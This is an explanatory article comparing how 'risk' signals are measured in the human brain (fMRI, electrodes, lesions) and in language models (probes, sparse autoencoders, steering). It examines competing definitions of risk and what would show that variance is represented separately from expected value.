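# Risk Representations in Language Models and in the Human Brain: Which Comparisons Hold

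## How risk signals are measured in brains and in language models

Neuroeconomics combines economics, psychology and neuroscience to study how people make decisions, including how the brain represents a choice's possible gains and losses and the uncertainty between them. Interpretability research studies the inner workings of artificial neural networks, including large language models. Researchers in both fields now describe internal signals of risk. A brain scan may show a region that responds more to uncertain gambles than to safe ones. In a language model, a "feature" (a recurring pattern in the model's activity) labeled "financial risk" may activate when the model processes a prompt. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, compare the search for such features to recording which brain regions "light up" when a person sees a face or hears music.

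The two signals are comparable only if they track the same quantity, both affect the choice, and play similar roles in it. If the brain region tracks how far apart a gamble's possible payoffs are, while the feature tracks any talk of debt and default, they measure different things that are both called "risk". Even if both signals affect the choice, one might estimate uncertainty while the other only makes cautious words more likely. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that, in both brains and artificial networks, the information an observer can decode may differ from the information the system uses, and that proving a part affects behaviour does not establish what the part does.

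Most of the experiments rely on calculating expected value, which is a gamble's average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. Kable (2025), in *Neuroeconomics*, gives a typical choice between $20 for sure and a 50% chance of winning $40. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20, the same as the sure payment, so someone who cared only about expected value would have no preference. The options differ in the spread of their outcomes, which neuroeconomists usually measure as outcome variance, the average squared distance from the expected value.

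### Measuring a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the usual way to study risky choices in healthy volunteers. It measures changes in blood oxygen rather than nerve impulses. When a brain region becomes more active, it uses more oxygen, but blood flow increases by more than it needs, and the scanner detects the extra oxygen-rich blood. The signal peaks about five to six seconds after a brief event and returns to baseline after 12 to 15 seconds, according to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*. Outside the primary visual cortex, the signal usually changes by only 0.5 to 1.5%.

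The image consists of small cubes, or voxels, often about three millimetres wide. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* puts the human cortex at an average of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a voxel of that size pools roughly a million of them. To look for a risk signal, researchers show a volunteer many gambles, calculate the expected value and variance of each, and fit an equation of this kind to every voxel:

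signal = β₀ + β₁ · (expected value) + β₂ · (outcome variance) + noise

To measure risk signals in the brain, researchers can regress a voxel's fMRI signal on the expected value and variance of each gamble, after stretching each event out in time to match the slow blood response. If the coefficient on variance, β₂, is reliably above zero, the signal rises with variance when expected value is held fixed. Because the experimenter chose the gambles, the change in the signal was caused by the gambles or by something that comes with them, such as closer attention. The regression cannot show whether the voxel's activity then contributed to the person's choice.

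A stronger fMRI signal is also hard to interpret. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, attributes the method's main limits to the brain's circuitry, so better scanners are unlikely to remove them. Excitation and inhibition in the cortex are tightly coupled, and both use energy. If they rise together, the blood signal can grow without the region sending out more impulses. In recordings from monkeys, the blood response stayed strong even when neurons had stopped firing, as long as the electrical signs of incoming activity remained. fMRI also can't easily distinguish task-specific processing from diffuse changes such as arousal. This is a particular problem for studying risk, because an uncertain gamble may also be more exciting.

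Electrodes inside the skull record the brain's electrical activity directly, rather than through its effects on blood. Surgeons implant them in patients with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and some patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics* notes that the recordings resolve millimetres and milliseconds. Surface grids cover a wide area of cortex, while depth electrodes reach further in but sample fewer places. The signal from an ordinary contact still reflects large populations of neurons across several cubic millimetres, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*.

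Recording single neurons requires thinner wires. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie from 2,286 neurons* describes a dataset from 29 patients, recorded with bundles of eight wires, each 40 micrometres thick. The equipment sampled the voltage 32,768 times a second, fast enough to register individual impulses. Coverage was limited because patients had about ten bundles each on average, and doctors chose every site for clinical reasons. Loosen, Kato and Gu (2024), in *Revisiting the role of computational neuroimaging in the era of integrative neuroscience*, add that most patients recorded this way have altered brains, which limits what the recordings reveal about everyone else. Researchers can place electrodes more freely in animals, but the results then come from a different species. Even a precise recording of a neuron that fires more for uncertain gambles shows only a correlation.

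Damage and stimulation provide evidence that a brain region contributes causally to a function. In lesion studies, researchers compare the location of brain damage with the abilities a patient has lost. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that this method can identify regions a function needs, whereas fMRI finds regions that take part in it. The best-known case is the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Lesion studies have no useful temporal resolution, and their spatial resolution is limited by the size and irregular shape of the injury. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) note in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* that the patient may have had undetected problems before the injury and that the brain reorganises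 itself afterwards. They add that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour, so a region that normally matters may look dispensable because the patient uses another system to perform the task.

Researchers can stimulate intact brain tissue by passing a small current through an implanted electrode, or by using transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts or excites the cortex through the skull. Transcranial magnetic stimulation allows controlled experiments on healthy people, but it is not very focused and reaches only some regions.

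Four regions come up again and again in this literature:

- The nucleus accumbens is a small region in the lower striatum, deep in the brain, whose activity rises when people anticipate reward.
- The anterior insula is the front part of a folded region of cortex with links to bodily arousal, uncertainty and aversive events.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and its activity correlates with how much an option is worth to the person choosing.
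- The amygdala is an almond-shaped cluster of cells in each temporal lobe, known above all for its part in emotional learning, including learning about threats.

### Reading and changing a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it carries a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, from layer to layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes a change from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so h becomes h + Block(h). The layer can also use the vectors of earlier tokens to compute the change. After the last layer, an output module turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Anything the model computes about a gamble in its prompt can affect the answer only through the residual stream.

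The simplest way to look for something in the residual stream is a linear probe. Researchers write many prompts that describe gambles, record the residual stream vector h for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes close to the gamble's known variance. The weights define a readout direction. The researchers then test the formula on new prompts. If it works, variance, or something correlated with it, can be recovered from the model's activity. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe mistaking a correlate for the variable itself as a standard hazard of probing in both neuroscience and AI research. The model also may not use the information that the probe recovers.

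A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the activity alone. It is a second, smaller network with two parts. An encoder E turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero for any given token. A decoder D then rebuilds h from that code. *Follow the Features* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which in the notation used here is:

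L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ · Σᵢ |zᵢ|, where z = E(h)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each active entry, so an entry stays active only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two other designs for achieving sparsity, one that keeps only the K largest entries and one that sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero.

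Each entry of the code has its own direction in the residual stream. To rebuild h, the decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its entry, sums the results and adds a constant. An entry together with its direction is called an SAE feature. Chen and colleagues used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for its open model Gemma-2-9B-IT, and obtained 131,000 features on subjects from finance to cooking.

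After training, a feature has only a number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages in which the feature is most active, and look for what they share. If the top passages contain "1998", "2021" and "18th century", the feature gets a label about dates. Another language model usually writes the label. Chen and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public database whose descriptions came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A label like "financial risk" therefore summarizes the text that activates the feature most. It doesn't describe the feature's weaker responses or its effect on the output, and assigning it doesn't require varying a probability or a payoff. The feature itself is also open to doubt, since an SAE's way of dividing up the model's activity is not the only possible one.

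Steering changes the activation h instead of only reading it. The researcher picks a vector v and a strength c, and replaces h with h + c·v while the model is running. A negative c pushes h in the opposite direction. The vector may be a probe's readout direction or, as in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), the decoder direction of one SAE feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a variant that holds ("clamps") a feature at a chosen strength whatever the text. Setting the feature to zero is a form of ablation, which means removing a part to see what fails. If the model's choices between gambles change under any of these interventions, the intervention caused the change.

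### Where the toolkits match

| In the brain | In a language model | What the method can show |
|---|---|---|
| Regressing a voxel's signal on variance | Training a linear probe for variance | Activity and variance go together |
| Lesion | Ablation | Behaviour depends on the part |
| Electrical or magnetic stimulation | Steering | Pushing the activity changes behaviour |

The two methods in the first row match less closely than they appear to, because they run in opposite directions. The voxel equation is an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from variance, while a probe is a decoding model, which predicts variance from activity. A probe is closer to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which decodes a variable from many voxels at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls probing and multi-voxel pattern analysis essentially equivalent. A probe can combine thousands of faint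 contributions to read variance even when no single unit responds visibly to it, so it is easier to show that a probe can read variance than that a particular voxel follows it. The voxel equation also includes expected value as a rival explanation, a term that a plain probe lacks. He and colleagues found that encoding models are comparatively rare in interpretability research.

The two fields differ most in how much access researchers have to the system they study. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) notes that researchers can observe every unit of an artificial network at once, under any condition they like. With the same prompt, random seed and computing set-up, a model also repeats the same calculations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A researcher can therefore run it twice, change one vector in the second run, and attribute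 the whole difference in output to that change. In brain studies, neurons may respond differently to identical trials, and a gamble is no longer new to a volunteer who has already seen it. Observing and changing a model's internal activity requires its weights, so outsiders can't do this with a company's closed model that is available only through an interface.

A voxel's signal sums the activity of roughly a million cells. If some of them fire more as variance rises and others fire less, the total may barely change. A voxel is also a location in the brain, whereas an SAE feature is a direction that can involve every number in the residual stream, and other features use the same numbers. An active feature therefore doesn't correspond to an active region of the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference, writing that brain regions often specialise, while nothing in a language model's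 design or training pushes it towards a clear division of labour.

The causal methods share a weakness because the rest of the system reacts to the intervention. In an example from Hu and colleagues, briefly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. Language models compensate too. After researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), later components partly make up for the loss within the same run. The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to what a part does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation beforehand and predicting which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. For example, steering a feature that is supposed to represent outcome variance should change the model's choices between gambles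 of equal expected value, but not the average payoff it reports when asked.

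## What "risk" means in each field

Outcome variance is one of several quantities that researchers call "risk". *The assessment of physical risk taking* notes that some theorists count only the size or probability of bad outcomes as risk, while other fields count any spread of outcomes, even when every outcome is good. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) combines both meanings in one definition, which covers situations with known outcome variance and behaviours that bring short-term rewards but have potential downsides.

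### Uncertain outcomes and bad outcomes

Economists usually reserve the word "risk" for uncertainty that someone can calculate. O'Neill and Schultz (2015), in *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, trace this usage to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from ambiguity in 1921. Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while under ambiguity the chooser knows only the outcomes. A bet on a fair coin is risky in Knight's sense, while a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours is ambiguous. Much of the text about danger that language models process is closer to ambiguity than to risk. For example, a news story about a struggling company rarely gives the probability that it will go bankrupt.

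Variance, the usual measure in neuroeconomics, requires known probabilities. For a gamble that pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ:

expected value (EV) = Σ pᵢ · xᵢ

variance = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − EV)²

O'Neill and Schultz give the example of two coin-toss games. One pays 90p for heads and 10p for tails, and the other pays 60p or 40p. Both have an expected value of 50p, but the variance is 1,600 in the first and 100 in the second. The first game is therefore riskier, although nobody can lose money in either.

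Variance is also different from the probability of winning. If a gamble pays a prize m with probability p and otherwise nothing, its variance is p(1 − p)m², which is largest when p is 0.5. By this measure, a 10% chance of a prize is as risky as a 90% chance of the same prize, though almost everyone would rather have the 90% chance.

Because variance squares each distance from the average, it ignores direction. Skewness cubes the distances, which keeps their sign:

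skewness = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − EV)³ / variance^(3/2)

A lottery ticket has positive skewness because it offers a small chance of an outcome far above the average, while owning an uninsured house has negative skewness because it carries a small chance of an outcome far below it. *Primate prefrontal neurons signal economic risk* treats skewness as a feasible measure of risk in its own right, though it calls variance the most basic one.

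Outside economics, "risk" mostly means hazard, or possible harm. O'Neill and Schultz quote the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, "the possibility of loss, injury, or other adverse or unwelcome circumstance". Researchers can measure financial risk in this sense as the probability of a loss, the largest possible loss, or the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. None of these measures includes possible gains.

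### Three gambles with the same variance

The definitions conflict even for simple gambles. Gamble A pays +10 or −10 at even odds. Gamble B pays −30 with probability 0.1 and +3.33 otherwise. Gamble C reverses B's signs, paying +30 with probability 0.1 and −3.33 otherwise.

| | A | B | C | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Variance | 100 | 100 | 100 | all equal |
| Chance of loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | C |
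| Largest loss | 10 | 30 | 3.33 | B |
| Chance of loss × size of loss | 5 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Skewness | 0 | −2.67 | +2.67 | B, if negative skewness counts as risk |

B's variance is 0.1 × 30² + 0.9 × 3.33² = 90 + 10 = 100. Its skewness is (0.1 × (−30)³ + 0.9 × 3.33³) / 1,000, or about −2.67.

Each gamble is the riskiest by at least one measure. Someone who dislikes frequent losses should avoid C, and someone who can't afford a large loss should avoid B. B is the riskiest by both skewness and largest loss, but these are different quantities. Adding 40 to each of B's payoffs removes any chance of a loss and leaves the variance and skewness unchanged.

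The gambles are not ambiguous, because the odds are given. If the odds of A were unknown, we could fill in only the largest loss in its column. Whether the gambles are hazardous depends on the units. Losing 30 cents is harmless, but losing 30 thousand dollars could force someone out of their home.

### Risk attitude and risky behaviour

Risk attitude describes how much the person or system choosing would give up to avoid or obtain variance, while everything in the table describes the gamble itself. Economists often measure risk attitude with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone values as much as the gamble. If a player would pay up to 2 to get out of gamble A, A's certainty equivalent for that player is −2. This is below the expected value of 0, so the player is risk averse. A player who would pay 2 to take part is risk seeking. Both may estimate A's variance accurately,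 so a signal that tracks variance doesn't show whether someone is risk averse or risk seeking.

Risk attitude can also change with the situation. O'Neill and Schultz report that their monkeys preferred riskier rewards to safe ones with the same expected value, and suggest that this was because each reward was only a little juice. People also tend to seek risk when the stakes are low, which researchers call the "playing for peanuts" effect.

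Risky behaviour is what someone actually does, such as smoking or gambling, and it can have causes other than a taste for variance. An impulsive person, for example, may place a large bet without liking uncertainty. Asp and colleagues asked 760 people how often they did various risky things and how they felt about risk in general. General risk preference predicted behaviour on its own but added little once the analysis included traits such as impulsivity, which was the strongest predictor. Preferences about health and social risks remained useful predictors. The study measured preferences by self-report rather than by certainty equivalents for gambles, but its results are still a reason not to infer an attitude from an action.

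### Testing the definitions in the brain

*Discriminating Formal Representations of Risk in Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Fukunaga, Purcell and Brown, 2018) used fMRI to test three measures of risk against one another: variance, loss probability and largest loss. Its five gambles each had three possible outcomes and an expected value of 30 points, but the three measures varied separately across them. On each of 180 trials, 25 volunteers chose between one of the gambles and a sure payment. The computer adjusted the payment until each person took each gamble about half the time. This mattered because the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, can respond more to choices that a person rarely makes.

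Activity in the anterior cingulate and the right inferior frontal gyrus, which is next to the anterior insula, rose with the variance of the chosen option. Neither the probability of loss nor the largest loss had a significant effect anywhere in the brain. The volunteers' certainty equivalents fell as variance rose, which shows that they were averse to variance. Their certainty equivalents were higher when the probability of loss was higher, which the researchers had not expected.

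A second test used regions that an earlier experiment had linked to risk. Variance had a clear effect in the right insula, no effect in the left, and a borderline effect in the anterior cingulate that would not have been significant in a two-sided test.

The fifth gamble probably accounts for much of the result, because it had more than ten times the variance of any other. Its published statistics fit a 5% chance of winning about 660 points, whereas the largest possible win in the other four was about 125. This made variance almost perfectly correlated with the largest possible win (r = 0.998) and nearly inseparable from skewness. Fukunaga and colleagues acknowledge that the brain regions may have responded to the largest win or to skewness instead of variance. They consider the largest win a less likely explanation, because earlier studies found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rather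 than this part of the cingulate, tracks the reward value of a chosen option.

The two loss measures are also hard to tell apart. The paper reports that all three measures were uncorrelated, but its printed values pair a 10% chance of loss with largest losses of 30 and 65, and a 25% chance with largest losses of 8 and 30. This pairing would make it harder to detect an effect of either measure. The experiment gives some evidence against the loss-based definitions in these regions, but it can't show that activity there follows variance rather than skewness.

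Wu, Bossaerts and Knutson (2011), in *The Affective Impact of Financial Skewness on Neural Activity and Choice*, deliberately varied skewness, using gambles shaped like A, B and C. The symmetric gamble had even odds of winning or losing $2.75. The negatively skewed one had a 12.5% chance of losing $7 and otherwise won $1, and the positively skewed one had a 12.5% chance of winning $7 and otherwise lost $1. A fourth gamble won or lost only $1. All four had an expected value of zero. Nineteen volunteers lay in the scanner and watched 196 of these gambles played for real money on a wheel. They made no choices during the scan, but afterwards they rated the gambles and ranked them by preference.

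While people waited for the outcome, the anterior insula was more active for both skewed gambles than for the $2.75 gamble. Variance can't explain this difference, because the skewed gambles had slightly less of it (7.0 against 7.6). The nucleus accumbens was more active for the positively skewed gamble than for any other. That difference was significant only at a threshold for regions chosen in advance, but people with a stronger accumbens response to the gamble also tended to rank it higher (r = 0.53).

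The volunteers rated the negatively skewed gamble as the riskiest, although it had only a 12.5% chance of a loss, against 87.5% for its mirror image, the positively skewed gamble. Their ratings fit the size of the worst loss better than the chance of losing. The insula response, which is associated with risk, didn't match the ratings, because it rose for the positively skewed gamble too.

Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2011), in *Deconstructing risk*, criticised this design for using only four gambles and leaving out choice. They made 60 lotteries with between three and nine outcomes, because two-outcome gambles don't allow variance and skewness to vary independently. The choices of their 23 volunteers fitted best when the value of a lottery was:

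value = EV + ρ · variance + λ · skewness

Here ρ and λ are a person's attitudes to variance and skewness. Activity in the anterior insula and the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, rose with positive skewness. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with negative skewness, and activity in a separate parietal region tracked variance.

Every outcome in those lotteries was a gain, so negative skewness meant a small chance of winning much less than usual. Wright, Symmonds and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable Influences of Skewness and Valence on Economic Choice and Neural Activity*, also varied skewness, using 100 lotteries that offered only gains and 100 mirror images that offered only losses. Their 27 volunteers took negatively skewed lotteries 61% of the time and positively skewed ones 29% of the time. The gap was nearly the same for gains as for losses, so the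 effect of skewness is distinct from that of loss. Wu's volunteers, by contrast, liked the negatively skewed gamble least. Avoidance is a poor guide to which gamble is risky, because it depends on people's attitudes as well as on the gamble.

### What model studies call risk

Studies of language models use "risk" at least as loosely, and few of them vary a probability or a payoff.

Several language-model papers define risk by what a text is about. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), one SAE feature is labelled as being about the credit or financial risk of an organisation or individual. This is closest to hazard, here the danger that a borrower won't repay. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) defines its "risk features" as the 24 SAE features whose average activation differs most between sentences about risk and other sentences. When a short document contained the relevant risk information, these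 features were about sixty times as active at that information as in a neutral document. Where the model made its decision, their activation no longer distinguished the two documents, even in cases where the model's behaviour did. The features detect that a text is about risk, which is different from measuring how much risk there is.

Chen and colleagues start from a list of 46 economic topics, including "Risk Aversion". They had a language model write short phrases on each topic in the style of a financial journalist, then assigned each SAE feature to the topic whose phrases activated it most strongly and selectively. To choose a single feature for their risk-aversion experiments, they also looked at its Neuronpedia label, which was "avoidance and caution in various contexts". Caution can be a response to variance, but also to a predictable harm, such as a burn from a hot stove.

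In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) come closer to the economic meaning by using lotteries. They asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to choose between pairs of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. From 3,000 choices, they built a map of which gambles the model preferred. They call this map the model's representation of risk, but it also reflects expected value. A certain $100 has the highest expected value on the map and no variance, so a model that simply preferred more money would rank it first. Isolating the model's attitude to risk would require comparing gambles with the same expected value.

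The same researchers also had the model rate 150 real-world events from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely risky"). The events included bungee jumping, betting on horses and "passing off somebody else's work as your own". These ratings measure perceived hazard, perhaps mixed with moral disapproval. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) looks at bet size, which measures risky behaviour.

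### A word list that mixes risk with loss

Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler method as a baseline for comparison. They recorded the model's residual stream for 20 risk words and 19 safe words, and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector:

v = average h for the risk words − average h for the safe words

The vector contains whatever differs consistently between the two lists. In the appendix, the risk list includes "loss" and the safe list includes "gain". Adding v to the model's activity therefore pushes it away from "gain" and towards "loss" as well as towards uncertainty. Under the economic definition, neither word belongs on either list, because gains and losses can each be certain or uncertain. B and C have the same variance, even though one threatens a large loss and the other offers a large gain.

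The problem goes beyond those two words. Only about a quarter of the risk words describe uncertainty without suggesting harm ("uncertainty", "volatility", "probability"). Others describe harm ("danger", "peril", "accident") or a willingness to take chances ("gamble", "daring"). The safe words include "certainty" and "predictability", but also "shelter", "protection" and "prudence". The resulting vector mixes variance, hazard and risk attitude with a general contrast between bad and good. If it made a model avoid a gamble, the cause could be pessimism about the outcome rather than dislike of uncertainty. In practice, it had little effect on the model's choices between gambles.

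A cleaner contrast would balance gains and losses on both sides. Researchers could subtract the activity for a guaranteed gain from the activity for an uncertain gain with the same expected value, do the same for losses, and average the two differences. Wright and colleagues used the same logic when they matched every lottery of gains with a lottery of losses.

Any comparison between a brain and a language model must use the same quantity for both. Gambles A, B and C provide a simple test of which quantity a signal represents in either system. A signal for variance should be equally strong for all three gambles, a signal for the chance of loss should be strongest for C, and a signal for the largest loss should be strongest for B.

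## What makes a representation separate

A signal that is equally strong for gambles A, B and C may track variance, which is 100 for all three. It may also track expected value, which is zero for all three. To show that a brain or a language model represents variance separately, researchers have to rule out expected value and anything else that goes along with variance. They use the word "separate" for at least four different findings:

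- Controlled decoding: a researcher can read variance from the activity even among gambles with the same expected value.
- Transfer: a decoder trained on one task also works on other tasks and, in a language model, on other wordings.
- Distinct coding: variance and expected value change the activity along different directions, or change the activity of different cells.
- Double dissociation: disturbing the variance signal changes only behaviour that depends on variance, and disturbing the expected-value signal changes only behaviour that depends on expected value.

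Controlled decoding depends on the choice of gambles. If every gamble offers a 50% chance of a prize m and otherwise nothing, the expected value and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) are both m/2. A decoder for one then also decodes the other, and no analysis of the recordings can separate them. Varying the probability solves this. A 25% chance of $40 and a 75% chance of $40 have the same variance, 300, but expected values of $10 and $30. Prompts introduce further correlates of risk, such as how many numbers the text contains, because a description of a gamble usually contains more numbers than a description of a sure payment.

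A decoder can pass that test and still depend on how the researcher presented the gambles, for example on the percentage signs in a prompt. Successful transfer to new material rules this out. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found such transfer in the primate prefrontal cortex. The animals judged whether two numbers were the same or different, and a decoder of that decision also worked on new pairs of numbers. For risk, the equivalent would be a decoder trained to read variance from lotteries that also reads it correctly from descriptions of investments.

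Double dissociation takes two interventions. Suppose that steering a variance feature changes a model's choices between gambles but not its reports of their average payoff. The reports might simply be harder to disturb than the choices. A second intervention, on expected value, can exclude this explanation if it changes behaviour that the first one left alone. Most choices depend on both variables, so the researcher needs tasks that depend on only one:

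| Signal to remove | Choices between two sure payments | Choices between gambles of equal expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Change | Stay the same |
| Variance | Stay the same | Change |

### Separate directions need not be perpendicular

Two variables can overlap in a system's activity and still be fully separable. Take a toy system whose activity h consists of two numbers. Each unit of expected value E adds (1, 0), and each unit of variance V adds (0.6, 0.8):

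h = E · (1, 0) + V · (0.6, 0.8)

The two directions meet at an angle of about 53 degrees. For a gamble with E = 20 and V = 5, the activity is (23, 4). A researcher who reads E along (1, 0), the direction in which E moves the activity, gets E + 0.6V, which is 23 instead of 20. This estimate rises with variance even when expected value is constant, so a pure value signal would look partly like a risk signal.

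Reading along (0, 1) gives 0.8V, or 4, whatever E is, and dividing by 0.8 recovers V = 5. Reading along (1, −0.75) gives the expected value whatever V is, here 23 − 0.75 × 4 = 20. The two variables would be inseparable only if both moved the activity along the same line.

When the activity is noisy, overlap between the two directions makes the clean readout noisier. The clean readout for E has a length of 1.25, so it amplifies equal, independent noise in the two numbers by 25% compared with reading along (1, 0). If the two directions were only ten degrees apart, it would amplify the noise almost sixfold.

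The example also shows how steering with a probe's weights can mislead. If later parts of the system use the clean readouts, adding (1, 0) to the activity raises E by 1 and leaves V unchanged, but adding the readout direction (1, −0.75) raises E by about 1.56 and lowers V by about 0.94. A researcher who steers with the probe's weights could therefore change risk-related choices while trying to change expected value, and wrongly conclude that the system can't separate risk from expected value.

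### Why a probe's weights differ from the pattern in the activity

A probe's weights can be quite different from the variable's activation pattern, which is what the variable adds to the activity. The simplest example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) has two channels. One records a signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel's weight is as large as the first's, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

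In their next, more extreme example, two experimental conditions differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2, the uninformative channel, twice the weight of channel 1. On its own, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The weighted sum reaches 0.92 because channel 2 helps cancel the noise in channel 1.

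Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activity. In this example, the covariance between the channels is −0.30 and the variance of channel 2 is 0.15. The pattern's entry for channel 2 is therefore −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, which correctly shows that channel 2 carries no information about the condition. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) applied the same correction to decoders trained on the brain's magnetic fields before comparing regions. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) warn against interpreting decoding models as models of how the brain processes information.

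For the same reason, perpendicular probe weights don't prove that two variables are coded separately. When E and V in the toy system vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no noise, the best linear probes for them point about 127 degrees apart. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.74 to only the second number makes the best probes perpendicular, although E and V still push the activity in the same two overlapping directions. So near-perpendicular probes for two gambling tasks don't show whether a model codes the tasks separately. Better evidence would come from comparing the activation patterns and checking that each readout stays constant when the other variable changes.

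### Mixed neurons and separate peaks

The simplest way for the brain to code expected value and variance separately would be to use a different set of neurons for each. But many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could decode every relevant aspect of the task from the population of neurons, even after removing individual cells' selectivity for that aspect.

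Two imaginary cells show how this is possible. Cell P fires when expected value is high. Cell Q fires when expected value and variance are both high or both low. Averaged over all the gambles, neither cell fires more for high variance than for low, so a researcher who tested the cells one at a time would find no response to variance. But together the cells determine variance, because activity in Q means that variance is high when P fires and low when P is silent.

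Cell Q is an example of nonlinear mixing, because its response to variance depends on expected value. In a cell that mixed the two linearly, variance would have the same effect at every expected value. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) notes that purely linear mixing is rare in recordings and lacks the computational advantages of nonlinear mixing. One such advantage, according to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025), is that a population can code several variables with minimal interference between their readouts. The recordings of number comparisons included neurons that mixed number and decision, but also dedicated neurons selective for only one of them.

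Mixed selectivity makes double dissociation harder to demonstrate in brains than in language models. A lesion or an electric current affects all the cells at its location, so if the same cells encode both variables, it would disturb both, even if each variable could be read out without interference from the other. In a language model, a researcher can change the activity along one direction and leave the other directions unchanged.

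Researchers often report the peak of an effect in a brain scan, meaning the voxel where it is strongest. Value and risk can peak in different voxels even if they don't have separate circuits. Haufe and colleagues point out that standard fMRI analysis treats each measurement as a sum of several simultaneous processes, which can appear at different strengths in different voxels. Suppose one voxel's signal is 1.0E + 0.9V and another's is 0.9E + 1.0V, where E is expected value and V is variance. Expected value peaks in the first voxel and variance in the second, although both voxels carry the two in almost equal amounts.

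A claim that two regions represent risk differently requires a direct test of the difference between them. Fukunaga and colleagues found a clear effect of variance in the right insula and none in the left, but that alone doesn't show that the two sides differ. Even a reliable difference may only mean that the regions contain different mixtures of neurons. Separate representations can also be mistaken for one, because a single activation peak can come from two intermingled groups of neurons.

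### Testing SAE features against the four standards

Each SAE feature has both a readout, the encoder weights that detect it, and a pattern, the decoder direction it adds to the reconstructed activity. *Steering LLMs?* cites Haufe and colleagues to support treating the decoder direction as the learned representation. But an SAE's training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so if its features meet any of the four standards, they do so only as a by-product.

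A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, a known problem called feature splitting. For example, "financial risk" might split into features for loans, currencies and insurance. No single feature would transfer to texts about all three topics, although the group might.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that text about any financial risk adds a direction r to the activity, and that text about bankruptcy adds r plus a perpendicular direction b, both of length 1. An SAE could rebuild the bankruptcy activity from two features, r and b, each at a strength of 1. The sparsity penalty given earlier would then be 2λ. It could also learn one bankruptcy feature that points along r + b, which rebuilds the same activity at a strength of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an SAE whose "financial risk" feature is inactive on text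 about bankruptcy. Ablating that feature would leave the information about bankruptcy risk in place, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on risk.

The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found that features varied with the seed across three language models and several SAE designs, and varied more in SAEs that keep only the K largest entries than in those with the penalty described above. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activity, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

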